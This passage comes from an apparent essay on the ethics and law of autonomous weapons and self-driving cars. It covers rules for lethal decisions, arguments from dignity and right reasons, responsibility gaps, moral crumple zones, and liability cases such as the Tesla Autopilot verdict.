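A checklist might help people decide whether to attack. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, imagines a program called WebGeneral that asks a platoon leader about the risks to soldiers and civilians and the importance of the target, then issues a judgement on the mission. The platoon leader would still make much of the moral judgement, since someone who rates a target's importance at eight out of ten has already made most of the decision. A fixed number can also be a bad rule. The officers who described Lavender said the Israeli army had set a number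 of acceptable civilian deaths, and people can apply such a limit as mechanically as a machine would.

Danaher mainly objects to the first premise, arguing that engineers do not have to write out moral principles if a program can infer them from many examples. He wrote this years before language models could discuss a moral dilemma at length, and their ability to do so makes the premise look false. But a program trained on 10,000 past attacks may still go wrong in an attack unlike any of them, which is where McDowell expected rules to fail. Purves and his co-authors meant their argument to hold for every possible machine. Whether it holds for a particular machine now seems to depend on how well that machine handles unfamiliar cases, which engineers would have to test.

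*A case for "killer robots"* quotes Burri (2018), who argues that the weapon needs no moral judgement. A conscientious commander can restrict its use to situations where it can recognise the conditions that make an attack permissible. She might send an underwater drone into a strait where every submarine is hostile. She has then done the moral reasoning, and the drone only has to recognise a submarine. This is a good reply as long as nothing important changes after she decides. But a warship with a hole below the waterline, whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat, is no longer a lawful target, and Sparrow notes that on radar it may look the same as one that can still fight.

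A drone could instead refer morally difficult cases to a person. Sparrow objects that recognising a difficult case takes as much judgement as resolving it, so a machine that lacks the judgement to resolve such cases can't identify them either. He overstates the problem, because a crude rule can refer more cases than necessary, such as every target with an unarmed person within 50 metres. That rule would miss some difficult cases but catch many others. Jamming is a more serious obstacle, since a drone that has lost its link cannot contact anyone.

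### Rules for unavoidable crashes

Traffic law and stopping distances settle most of a driverless car's decisions, so it rarely faces anything like the question about the bakery. Philosophers have mostly worried about crashes that the car can no longer avoid. These resemble the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. If a car is bound to hit either an old man or a child, its designers may have decided which one long before the crash.

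In the Moral Machine, an online survey by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, visitors saw pictures of a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve, based on who would die in each case. In 2018, the researchers reported in *Nature* on about 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories. People most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia.

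The survey measures average opinion, which doesn't establish that a rule is correct. Its participants were volunteers, not a representative sample of their countries. They also knew for certain who would die, whereas a real car has a fraction of a second to act on an uncertain estimate of what is in front of it.

A commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry had rejected the most striking of these preferences a year earlier. One of the 20 rules for automated driving in its 2017 report forbids a car in an unavoidable crash from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The same rule allows software designed to reduce the number of injuries in general but forbids offsetting one victim against another. These two provisions are hard to reconcile when a car could hit one person instead of five.

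The commission also thought that nobody could write a fully satisfactory rule for choosing between one human life and another, because so much depends on the actual situation. This is close to McDowell's view, but the commission still approved of automated cars, provided that they caused less harm than human drivers. That seems right, because if these dilemmas are very rare, the lack of a perfect rule for them is a poor reason to keep a car off the road when it would prevent many ordinary crashes.

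In 2016 Noah Goodall, an American transport researcher, argued that designers should think less about trolley problems and more about managing risk. In an invented example, a car that passes close to a cyclist creates a 6 in a billion chance of serious injury for her and a 1 in a billion chance for the people in the car. Moving further out, towards the oncoming traffic, lowers her risk to 3 in a billion and raises theirs to 5. Passing close has the lower total risk, 7 in a billion against 8, but it puts most of that risk on the cyclist, who has no car body to protect her. Somebody has to decide how to share the risk, even though nobody is choosing a victim.

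Rules suit choices such as how a car should overtake a cyclist better than they suit proportionality in war. Cars overtake cyclists millions of times, so a company can publish its rule, cyclists can complain about it, and engineers can see what happens when they change it. A commander deciding whether to strike a lorry outside a bakery may never see that combination of facts again.

### MacIntosh's defence of automatic rules

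MacIntosh thinks a machine's reliance on rules, which Purves and his co-authors treat as a defect, is the best reason to use one. He argues that the purpose of the rule of law is to have people live by principles that apply impartially to everyone. Judges, police officers and soldiers fall short of this because they have prejudices, get tired and give in to temptation. A machine could apply the rules tirelessly and without bias, so he concludes that anyone who values the rule of law should want to automate it as far as possible. The programmers are fallible too, but they can work without the pressure of battle and have colleagues, overseers and interest groups check the result.

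He applies this to a country tempted to arm one side in a civil war but afraid that its allies would use the weapons for revenge. Autonomous weapons that the country programmed itself might spare more lives and leave a better chance of peace. He also thinks critics demand too much of machines. A private doesn't have to plan a campaign and a police officer doesn't have to write laws, so a robot needs only enough morality for its own role. Many officials already work like slow parts of a machine, for example when they decide from a checklist whether to admit a refugee.

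MacIntosh concedes that his argument may assume too simple a view of law. A machine can apply law that consists of clear rules, but if law is a continuing debate about what the rules mean and whether they fit a case, a machine might take over only routine work such as parking fines. He suggests that a machine judge could still manage by picking at random among the interpretations the two sides proposed, then searching earlier cases for statements to support its choice. He says we might find the verdict perfectly plausible. But the loser would have lost by chance, and the written reasons would not be the real reasons for the verdict.

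The rule of law also requires more than impartiality. The Massachusetts program ran the same comparison on every driver's photograph, yet people lost their licences before they could object. An official could have given them notice and a hearing first, but an engineer could have done the same by making the program wait a month before revoking a licence. In that case, the drivers needed time to object more than they needed a human decision.

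In an earlier paper, MacIntosh (2014), in *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*, criticises the demand that a person reconsider every attack just before the weapon kills. He gives several cases in which this could do harm:

- A commander may understand the situation best when she launches the weapon, and may later be confused or tempted to abandon a sound plan.
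- A radio link that lets her recall the weapon may also let the enemy take control of it.
- Confirming a necessary killing may traumatise her, or harden her so that she is more likely to do wrong later.
- If several operators each launch a drone at one target, each may recall his own when he learns that it will probably be the fatal one, and nobody completes the attack.

He accepts that she should reconsider if she learns that many more people will die than she expected. Otherwise, he says, getting the decision right matters more than who or what makes it.

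An enemy could indeed hijack the link. But MacIntosh's first case works only when later information is worse than earlier information, and the later information was better when a Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado. His case about trauma can also count against him, because an army whose soldiers feel nothing when they kill has one less reason for restraint. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, argues that ethical thinking is already eroding in armed forces that rely on AI, and that it may erode in public life too.

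*Crimes of Dispassion* quotes the philosopher Günther Anders, who feared in the early atomic age that people could become like screws in a machine, contributing to acts whose effects they could not imagine and would not approve. A human checkpoint won't necessarily prevent that. An officer who hurries through the names from Lavender is in much the same position, even though he approves every strike.

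### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser made a second objection in the same paper. They ask readers to imagine a sociopath who joins the army when a neighbour invades his country. In the passage that Dombrovszki quotes, this soldier takes no pleasure in hurting people, and he attacks only lawful targets with proportionate force. But he fights because he likes following orders, and the harm he does never strikes him as a reason to stop. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong to send him to war, they argue, should think the same about an autonomous weapon. Their argument runs as follows:

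1. Whoever decides whether a person lives or dies must act for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons at all, because it has no beliefs or attitudes about what counts for or against an act.
3. So it is wrong to let a machine decide whether a person lives or dies.

They allow that other considerations can outweigh this wrong, for instance if the machine makes far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The need to protect one's own troops could also outweigh it. Strawser had argued in 2010 that commanders should not expose soldiers to unnecessary risk, and used that principle to defend remotely piloted drones in a just war.

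The first premise goes further than the traditional theory of just war. Dombrovszki points out that the theory requires right intention of the leaders who take a country to war, and it is debatable whether every soldier needs it too. Because soldiers act under orders, it may be enough that their commanders have good reasons. Purves and his co-authors extend the requirement to everyone who fights. Their motive is understandable, since most people think worse of a soldier who kills a lawful target out of racial hatred than of one who does so reluctantly to defend a town.

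That example can also support using the machine. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, observes that a machine cannot act for the wrong reasons, as real soldiers sometimes do. He thinks it morally better to send the machine than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act well. On this ground, only soldiers who always acted for the right reasons would be preferable, and even they might not be if the machine could save enough lives.

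Young's ranking depends on how bad it is to have no reasons, compared with having bad ones. The story of the sociopath is not a reliable guide to this, because readers have to assume that he will always obey the laws of war, which is hard to believe of a man who doesn't care about suffering. Some of their unease may be fear of what he will do when nobody gives him orders. An autonomous weapon can go wrong too, but it has no personal motives to act on.

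Even if the second premise is true and the machine has no reasons, there can still be reasons for the attack, because the people who send the weapon have them. When Lipa and Bober attacked the warehouse in Borysivka, they had a reason to attack that building, and it did not matter that the drone had none when it dived. A commander who sends a drone to search for targets has a reason to attack lorries on a certain road, but not the particular lorry that the drone finds. The objection is therefore much stronger against searching weapons than against terminal guidance.

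A driverless car can't act for reasons either, and it may sometimes have to "choose" whom to hit. Dombrovszki summarises two replies from Purves and his co-authors. Driverless cars have a peaceful purpose, so lethal decisions are not part of their normal work. They would also rarely face such decisions, while an autonomous weapon would make them all the time. If these replies fail, Purves and his co-authors would accept that any AI which could make serious moral decisions should meet a high standard before anyone uses it, and that perhaps no autonomous system could meet it.

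Dombrovszki is not persuaded by either reply. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets in a just war, so he would count only accidental killings of civilians, which greatly narrows the gap between weapon and car. He also asks how many lethal decisions would be too many. As for purpose, he argues that an army in a just war may use autonomous weapons to protect innocent people and restore peace sooner.

But his count combines two different things. A car that kills a pedestrian it failed to detect in fog has not decided to kill her, and nearly all road deaths happen like that. A car that detects her and brakes doesn't do so out of concern for her, but she has no more reason to mind than she would with a seat belt. If acting for the right reasons matters mainly when someone means to harm another person, the reply about purpose succeeds and the one about frequency adds little.

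### Death by algorithm

The objection from dignity starts with the person who is about to die. It has these steps:

1. Even an enemy soldier has dignity, so nobody may kill him without considering him as a person.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects him, nobody considers him as a person.
3. So the weapon violates his dignity, even if he is a lawful target.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues that public morality and human dignity require people rather than machines to make life-and-death decisions, and that this requirement should be written into law. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that a human being should decide whether to use lethal force and bear responsibility for each death. He later wrote that people facing an autonomous weapon cannot even try to appeal to their enemy's humanity.

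Sparrow bases his version of the argument on Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1972 that even in war, people must treat one another as subjects rather than as parts of a situation. On this view, a soldier who asks whether the man in his sights is a civilian or has surrendered acknowledges that the man may have a right to be left alone. If a machine makes that check, however accurately, the two sides do not relate to each other as subjects.

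The obvious reply is that killing people with shells and landmines doesn't respect them either. An artillery crew fires at coordinates without knowing who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but few people think all artillery is an affront to dignity. The reply is particularly awkward for Purves and his co-authors when applied to smarter mines. A mine that could recognise soldiers and spare children would be a great improvement on an ordinary one, yet they accept that it would also be open to an objection that doesn't apply to the ordinary mine, because it would select whom to kill without the right reasons.

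In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins look for a moral difference between autonomous weapons and other ways of killing at a distance. They suggest that soldiers on both sides are parties to a kind of contract, in which each gives up only the right not to be attacked by other human beings. On this view, an army breaks the contract by sending a robot but not by firing a shell. However, it is hard to see when soldiers agreed to such terms. Conscripts agreed to very little, and volunteers who signed up before these weapons existed are unlikely to have considered them.

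Sparrow identifies a further weakness in his own argument. The claim that nobody decides whether the target lives or dies holds only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is a tool, the killer is the person who sent it, and she may have thought hard about what she was doing. Sparrow therefore argues instead that using such a weapon expresses contempt for its targets, though what a weapon's use expresses depends partly on convention. Armies already forbid soldiers to mutilate enemy corpses for a similar reason, since mutilation shows contempt for the dead even though it cannot hurt them. Sparrow thinks this is enough to justify a ban on autonomous weapons. But if soldiers came to regard these weapons as they regard artillery, using them would no longer express the same contempt.

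Victims may also care less about who decides than about staying alive. Sparrow discusses a claim by Brian Williams that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes on militants to operations by the Pakistani army, which were much more destructive. He replies that such consent is coerced, because an attacker who says "accept the drones or we will send the army" leaves people no good choice. He is right that their preference doesn't give anyone permission to attack, but it is still evidence of what they value. Someone who objects to autonomous weapons for the sake of victims' dignity should take that evidence seriously.

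MacIntosh questions whether a personal decision is always more respectful. In his 2014 paper he compares two ways of attacking a room of people who have to be stopped. In the first, the attacker throws in a grenade. In the second, the attacker moves among them at superhuman speed, pushing shrapnel into each body and deciding who will die and who will only be maimed. The injuries are the same, but MacIntosh finds the second way morally worse. German law on dignity reflects a similar concern. In 2006 the country's constitutional court struck down a law that let the government shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because doing so would have treated the innocent passengers as mere objects, even though people would have made the decision with great care. The ban on choosing crash victims by age follows much the same thinking, so on the road dignity is a reason against selecting victims, whether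 a person or a machine does it.

When a machine takes over the decision to fire, the chance of mercy is lost. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described seeing an enemy soldier run along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, because a man in that state was plainly a fellow creature. The soldier was a lawful target, and accurate software would have fired. A machine would also remove the danger of soldiers who are crueller than the rules allow, and on Arkin's evidence such cruelty might be more common than mercy. But a designer who values mercy has a reason to keep a person in the decision, however accurate target recognition becomes. That reason applies only if the person can see the target and has time to relent, so it usually doesn't apply to an artillery crew.

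### Differences between a car and a weapon

One proposed difference between driverless cars and autonomous weapons is that people consent to the risks of the road. Passengers choose to get into a driverless taxi, but pedestrians hardly have a choice, because they can't live without crossing streets. Nobody asked the woman who died in Tempe whether Uber could test its software near her. Volunteer soldiers, however, have in some sense accepted that the enemy will try to kill them. If consent were decisive, an autonomous attack on a professional soldier would be easier to justify than a driverless car that endangers a child.

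Shared benefit is a better candidate for the difference between driverless cars and autonomous weapons. Most people both impose and bear risks on the road, so if driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, nearly everyone is safer. Civilians in a war may likewise be safer under an accurate weapon than a less accurate one, but they would be safer still if nobody attacked them, and the enemy soldier gains nothing. The difference is weaker for a car that is still being tested, because people on nearby streets bear the risk immediately, while the benefit may come years later or never. It also depends on the cars being safer, and the evidence for that is thin outside Waymo's service.

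The clearest difference between a self-driving car and an autonomous anti-personnel weapon is that the weapon is meant to kill people, regardless of which machine causes more deaths. A company that imposes a small risk on many people can justify the practice as a whole in advance, using crash rates and published rules. But someone who sets out to kill owes a reason for killing that particular person. A pilot watching a soldier through a drone's camera can give one, while a commander who launched a weapon that searches for its own targets six hours earlier can say only what kinds of people she allowed it to attack.

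An accurate weapon would attack only people whom there was good reason to attack, but something would still be lost, because no person would have considered that reason in each case. If that were the only loss, it would be hard to argue that it matters more than the 15 mistakes that Danaher's machine avoids in every 100 attacks. The loss also doesn't support a human checkpoint for a Patriot battery that fires at an incoming missile, because the missile carries no people.

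## Who is responsible when no person approved the act?

If an officer approves a strike that kills the wrong people, a court can at least ask her why. If the drone chose the target itself, everyone may have an excuse. The officer who launched it did not choose the victims, its programmers could not have predicted that particular mistake, and there is no point in putting a drone on trial. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The argument for it is short:

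1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a machine acts on its own decision, there may be nobody who had both control over that act and the ability to foresee it.
3. The machine cannot be to blame.
4. So nobody is to blame, although we would blame a human being who had done the same thing.

Lightning also kills people without anyone being to blame, but lightning has not taken over a job from a soldier or a driver.

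### Learning machines and killer robots

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He began with how users and manufacturers share responsibility for ordinary machines. The user knows from a manual or common knowledge what a machine will do, so she accepts responsibility for the results when she switches it on. She is at fault if she burns down her house with a candle, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

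A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement because its behaviour changes after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagined a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting at great expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, since the lift had changed its own settings. Some of these machines learn by trial and error, so they make mistakes even when they are well made.

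Matthias considered a human checkpoint for another of his examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. An expert could confirm each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he pointed out that if there were an expert for every machine, nobody would need the machine. That is true of a remote clinic, but many organisations automate decisions that their staff could still review, and for them the responsibility gap is partly a choice.

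Driverless cars fit his description less well than the lift does. Companies generally train and test the software before installing it, so they can estimate how often the cars will crash, though they can't predict a particular crash. Several replies to the argument depend on that difference.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not misidentified them. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow looked for someone to try in the pilot's place:

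- The programmer is not to blame if she warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. And the more the weapon learns from experience, the less its behaviour reflects her work, much as parents stop answering for their children once they have left home.
- The commander took a risk when she sent the weapon, as an officer does when he fires artillery. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, punishing her means punishing her for choices that she did not control.
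- Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer, and in such a way that we would owe it an apology if it turned out to be innocent. It would then be a kind of person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too immature to bear the blame for what they do. He believes that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he argues, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and their relatives never learn who was responsible or why. Blaming the commander anyway would be unfair to her. He concludes that autonomous weapons wrong either their victims or the officers who use them.

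No known weapon acts for reasons of its own, as the aircraft Sparrow imagines does. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia was pursuing objects that looked like propane tanks. Sparrow accepts that a weapon that is merely unpredictable may be similar enough to artillery for its commander to take the blame. In passing, he raises a more realistic problem: whether a fighter pilot is responsible for attacking an aircraft because software wrongly labelled it as hostile. The same could be asked about a Patriot crew, or about the officers who said they approved names from Lavender in 20 seconds. So there can be a gap in responsibility even when a person makes the final decision.

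### Four kinds of gap

People who say that nobody is responsible may mean that nobody will pay, that nobody deserves punishment or that nobody can explain what happened. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) separates the first two. Compensation is an easier problem than punishment, because lawmakers can make a company pay for harm it could not have foreseen, or set up an insurance fund. Psychological experiments suggest that people who suffer harm look for a culprit and want the punishment to match the guilt. As robots cause more of the harm, Danaher expects people to keep looking but often find nobody who deserves punishment. Even where the makers share some blame, it may be slight and would be spread across large teams of programmers.

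One could object that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it, so there is nothing to put right. Danaher largely accepts this, but he worries that frustrated people will punish a scapegoat. Fining a company may not satisfy them. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished as well as their banks.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem further.

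| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A self-driving car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the act to other people | A doctor cannot tell a patient why the software made its diagnosis |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain and justify a decision to the public | A contractor cannot or will not say why its software made mistakes with people's welfare benefits |
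| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and are able and willing to do it | Soldiers know the law but lack the training to resist pressure to misuse a new weapon |

Of the four gaps, only the culpability gap concerns blame, and none requires a machine that learns. Large organisations have long had what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that nobody can fairly be blamed for it. The Massachusetts program that revoked driving licences only compared photographs, but a driver who received its letter could still have struggled to find an official who knew why it was sent. AI makes this problem worse by involving more companies in a decision and by using software that even its designers cannot fully explain.

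The division also helps in judging the replies to Matthias and Sparrow, because a reply can close one gap and leave another open.

### Does the machine decide anything?

One reply is that an autonomous weapon never makes its own decisions. Robillard (2018) argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that Sparrow's case rests on an incoherent idea, a machine that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. If the machine really decides, it should answer for its decisions. Otherwise it only carries out what people decided earlier, when they wrote the code, chose the training data and gave the orders, and those people share responsibility as the members of any institution do.

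Robillard is right that people should not treat "the machine decided" as an excuse. But he considers only full moral agents and mere instruments, which leaves out the cases in between. A guard dog, for example, selects whom to bite, but people don't hold it morally responsible. Philosophers can say that a machine decides in this limited sense, as when a driverless car "decides" to stop at a red light, without supposing that it has a conscience.

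People can set a rule or train a system without deciding about the particular cases it will later apply to. A shopkeeper who promises a prize to the thousandth customer has not decided to give it to the particular woman who turns out to be that customer. Similarly, engineers who label pictures of lorries to train a drone have not decided about the particular lorry it finds six months later.

The reply therefore helps most with moral and public accountability, because it identifies the people who have to explain the system. It doesn't close the culpability gap, since each of them may have done a small job carefully. *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (Schulzke, 2013) offers a more definite way to divide responsibility, based on the chain of command that armies already use to distribute it. A general who approved the weapon, a planner who chose the area and a captain who launched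 it can each answer for a different choice. This works well when one of them chose badly, but there may still be no one to blame when all of them chose reasonably.

### Answering for a risk

Sparrow's commander escapes blame because she did not control what the weapon did. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, thinks she controlled enough. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

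- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a region and attack lawful targets, and it bombs surrendering soldiers because it mistakes them for fighters. She did not control that bombing, since the same order on another day would not have led to it. But she does control the risk that the drone will attack the wrong people, because the risk arises each time she gives the order and would not exist without it. Similarly, a man who spins the cylinder of a half-loaded revolver and fires it at a sleeping stranger does not control whether a bullet comes out, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

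The revolver is an easy case because nothing could justify the risk. A commander may have a good reason to launch, which makes it less obvious what she has done wrong. Himmelreich allows that she can be responsible without being to blame, in the sense that she has to explain herself and perhaps apologise. He also leaves aside what she knew, so a commander whom the manufacturer misled about the error rate would have had control but not foresight. His reply closes the moral accountability gap for nearly every launch that a commander could have refused, but it closes the culpability gap only when she knew, or should have known, that the risk was too high.

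Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons with child soldiers, because there is no doubt that the adults are responsible when a warlord arms children. Someone who lets a learner driver take a car out alone is also negligent, even if the learner can almost drive. In the same way, an army that gives a lethal task to a machine not yet fit for it is responsible for the results.

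Simpson and Müller use the example of a bridge to show a different gap in responsibility. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes, and Simpson and Müller call these limits its tolerance level. If the bridge falls, an engineer is to blame if she put too much sand in the concrete, and a driver is to blame if he took a seven-ton lorry over a five-ton limit. But nobody is to blame if the bridge falls in a once-in-300-years flood and building a stronger one would have been a waste of money.

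A weapon could have a tolerance level too. Governments would set how reliably it must avoid attacking non-combatants, engineers would have to meet that standard, and commanders would have to use it only in the conditions it was built for. Simpson and Müller think it could be permissible to use a weapon that attacked, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, provided that it put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would and that the risk was as low as technically possible. They think nobody would then be to blame for those deaths. They compare this to a dam above a village. The dam could burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers are still better off if they are less likely to drown than before.

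Their reply accepts a culpability gap and argues that it is sometimes harmless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming what it sets out to prove. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge because they have built thousands of bridges, but nobody has settled what it means for a weapon that may behave in ways its designers never saw. The comparison with human armies also depends on how often the weapon attacks. If soldiers wrongly hit civilians in 4% of 1,000 attacks, they carry out 40 wrongful attacks. Drones with a 2% rate would carry out 100 if the army used them for 5,000 attacks because they were cheap.

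### Accepting responsibility in advance

A senior officer could also agree before a mission to answer for whatever the weapon does, even if she could not have prevented it. Danaher discusses a civilian version, in which the senior managers of a company that releases a robot take responsibility for its acts as military commanders do for their troops. The managers would have fair warning and a strong reason to take precautions, such as building in an off switch. He thinks this might work but warns that it may clash with people's sense of who deserves punishment.

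People can take on a debt by agreeing to pay it, but they cannot take on guilt that way. A woman who volunteers to serve a burglar's prison sentence does not become guilty of burglary. The best reason for having someone sign for an autonomous weapon before launch is that she then has to find out how often it fails and refuse to use it if nobody can tell her. If she signs without asking, she has done something wrong herself. Such agreements mainly close the active responsibility gap, and they close the culpability gap only when the person who signed neglects these duties.

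The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that people hold one another responsible in several ways, such as judging someone's character, asking for reasons, expressing anger, demanding an apology or imposing a penalty. He says they adapt these practices to new situations, and when one doesn't fit, another usually will. His argument is persuasive about accountability, because a company can always explain what it tested and change its software after a crash, but it is less persuasive about culpability. If a careful company sells a good car and the car kills someone, it is appropriate to ask the company for reasons, but there is still no one who deserves blame. Tigard could reply that no one needs to be blamed, which would bring him close to Simpson and Müller.

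The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers the remaining option, punishing the machine. Danaher notes that people sometimes blame machines. In one experiment on a delivery robot, participants blamed it more when it was more autonomous and less when it explained what it was doing. He sees a danger in satisfying people this way, since manufacturers could design robots to attract blame and so avoid it themselves.

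### The moral crumple zone

A company can also let blame fall on the nearest person, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

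One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel suggested to the operators that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. This and other instruments misled the operators into cutting back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission named their actions as the main reason a small fault became a serious accident, though it also criticised their training, their instructions and the design of the control room.

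A weak checkpoint can, on purpose or by accident, turn a person into a crumple zone who takes the blame for an act she had little power to prevent. The organisation puts her between the decision and the act, gives her too little time or information to judge the decision, and records her approval. If commanders are not to blame for choices they could neither control nor foresee, a reviewer who had 20 seconds and could not see the evidence is not to blame either. The checkpoint then hides the responsibility gap, because the recorded approval makes the reviewer appear responsible.

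One reasonable test of a reviewer's responsibility is whether a competent, attentive person in the same position could have prevented the harm. The Cruise assistants in San Francisco had almost no time to understand that a woman was under the car, so blaming them would be unfair. The Tempe case is less clear, because the operator could probably have prevented the crash if she had been watching the road. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors declined to charge Uber. She bears some of the blame, but prosecuting only her leaves out Uber's poor oversight of its operators.

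Reviewers can also be at fault, as when an officer knows that her check is a sham and chooses to keep approving strikes. A checkpoint too weak to prevent an error may still help investigators hold the designers of the process accountable if it records what the reviewer saw, how long she took and what the software recommended.

People can also shift blame to the machine. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that the most pressing danger is commanders who use AI as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility to judge, rather than machines with moral standing. He attributes this to competition with capable rivals, which makes hesitation look like weakness. If he is right, commanders themselves create part of the responsibility gap that philosophers describe.

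### Who pays for a car crash

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility away from the person in the driver's seat. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company must agree to take responsibility for how it drives. The person in the seat becomes a "user-in-charge", whom prosecutors generally can't charge if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. She still has to insure the car and respond when it signals her to take over. The regulator can fine the company, order it to make changes or suspend the authorisation. Hiding safety information is a crime, and senior managers may also face prosecution for it. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

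This largely prevents the user from becoming a crumple zone, if the car gives her enough warning before it hands over. It also serves the purpose of the advance agreements, since the company knows from the start that it has to answer for the driving. A British law of 2018 makes the insurer compensate anyone a self-driving car injures, so the victim doesn't have to find out whose code was wrong. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

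The European Union has concentrated on the manufacturer. Under its Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult for the victim to prove, courts can presume one, provided that it is likely. A company that controls a car's software updates remains liable for defects they introduce.

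The directive doesn't cover every injury, because a car can hurt someone without being defective. Manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country removes that defence. This exception could matter most for the unforeseeable behaviour that worried Matthias. Other rules can cover such cases. In Germany, for instance, a car's keeper is liable for almost any injury the car causes, whoever or whatever was driving.

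A jury may divide the blame between a company and the person supervising its software, as one did in the United States. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida on Autopilot, which requires the driver's constant attention, when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million as punishment.

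Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The victims' side argues that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla replied in November 2026 that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

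Others have taken sides because the case could set an example. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would cut them to about $129 million. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). A Florida senate bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver assistance systems stalled in committee in March.

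The jury assigned two thirds of the blame to McGee, the supervisor, who was plainly at fault. It might have given him all of it if it had looked only at the last person who could have stopped the car, but it also considered whether Tesla had encouraged him to rely on the system too much. The punitive damages also go some way towards closing Danaher's retribution gap, because the jury used them to condemn the company for its own misconduct. If a careful company's driverless taxi killed someone in an accident that nobody could have foreseen, a court could order compensation but would have no reason to punish anybody.

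### Who answers for a strike

It can be hard to hold anyone criminally responsible for an unlawful autonomous strike because war crimes usually require intent. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a crime if the attacker does it intentionally. A commander who knows that her drone misidentifies 2% of its targets doesn't intend to kill civilians, and she doesn't know that a particular launch will kill them. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in some cases, so a commander who ignored an obvious danger might have been guilty there.

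Intent is easier to establish when the plan was unlawful. If someone deliberately sent the Zaporizhzhia drone against a civilian petrol station, they may have committed a war crime regardless of which target its software then selected. A commander whose plan was lawful but whose weapon went wrong is harder to hold legally responsible.

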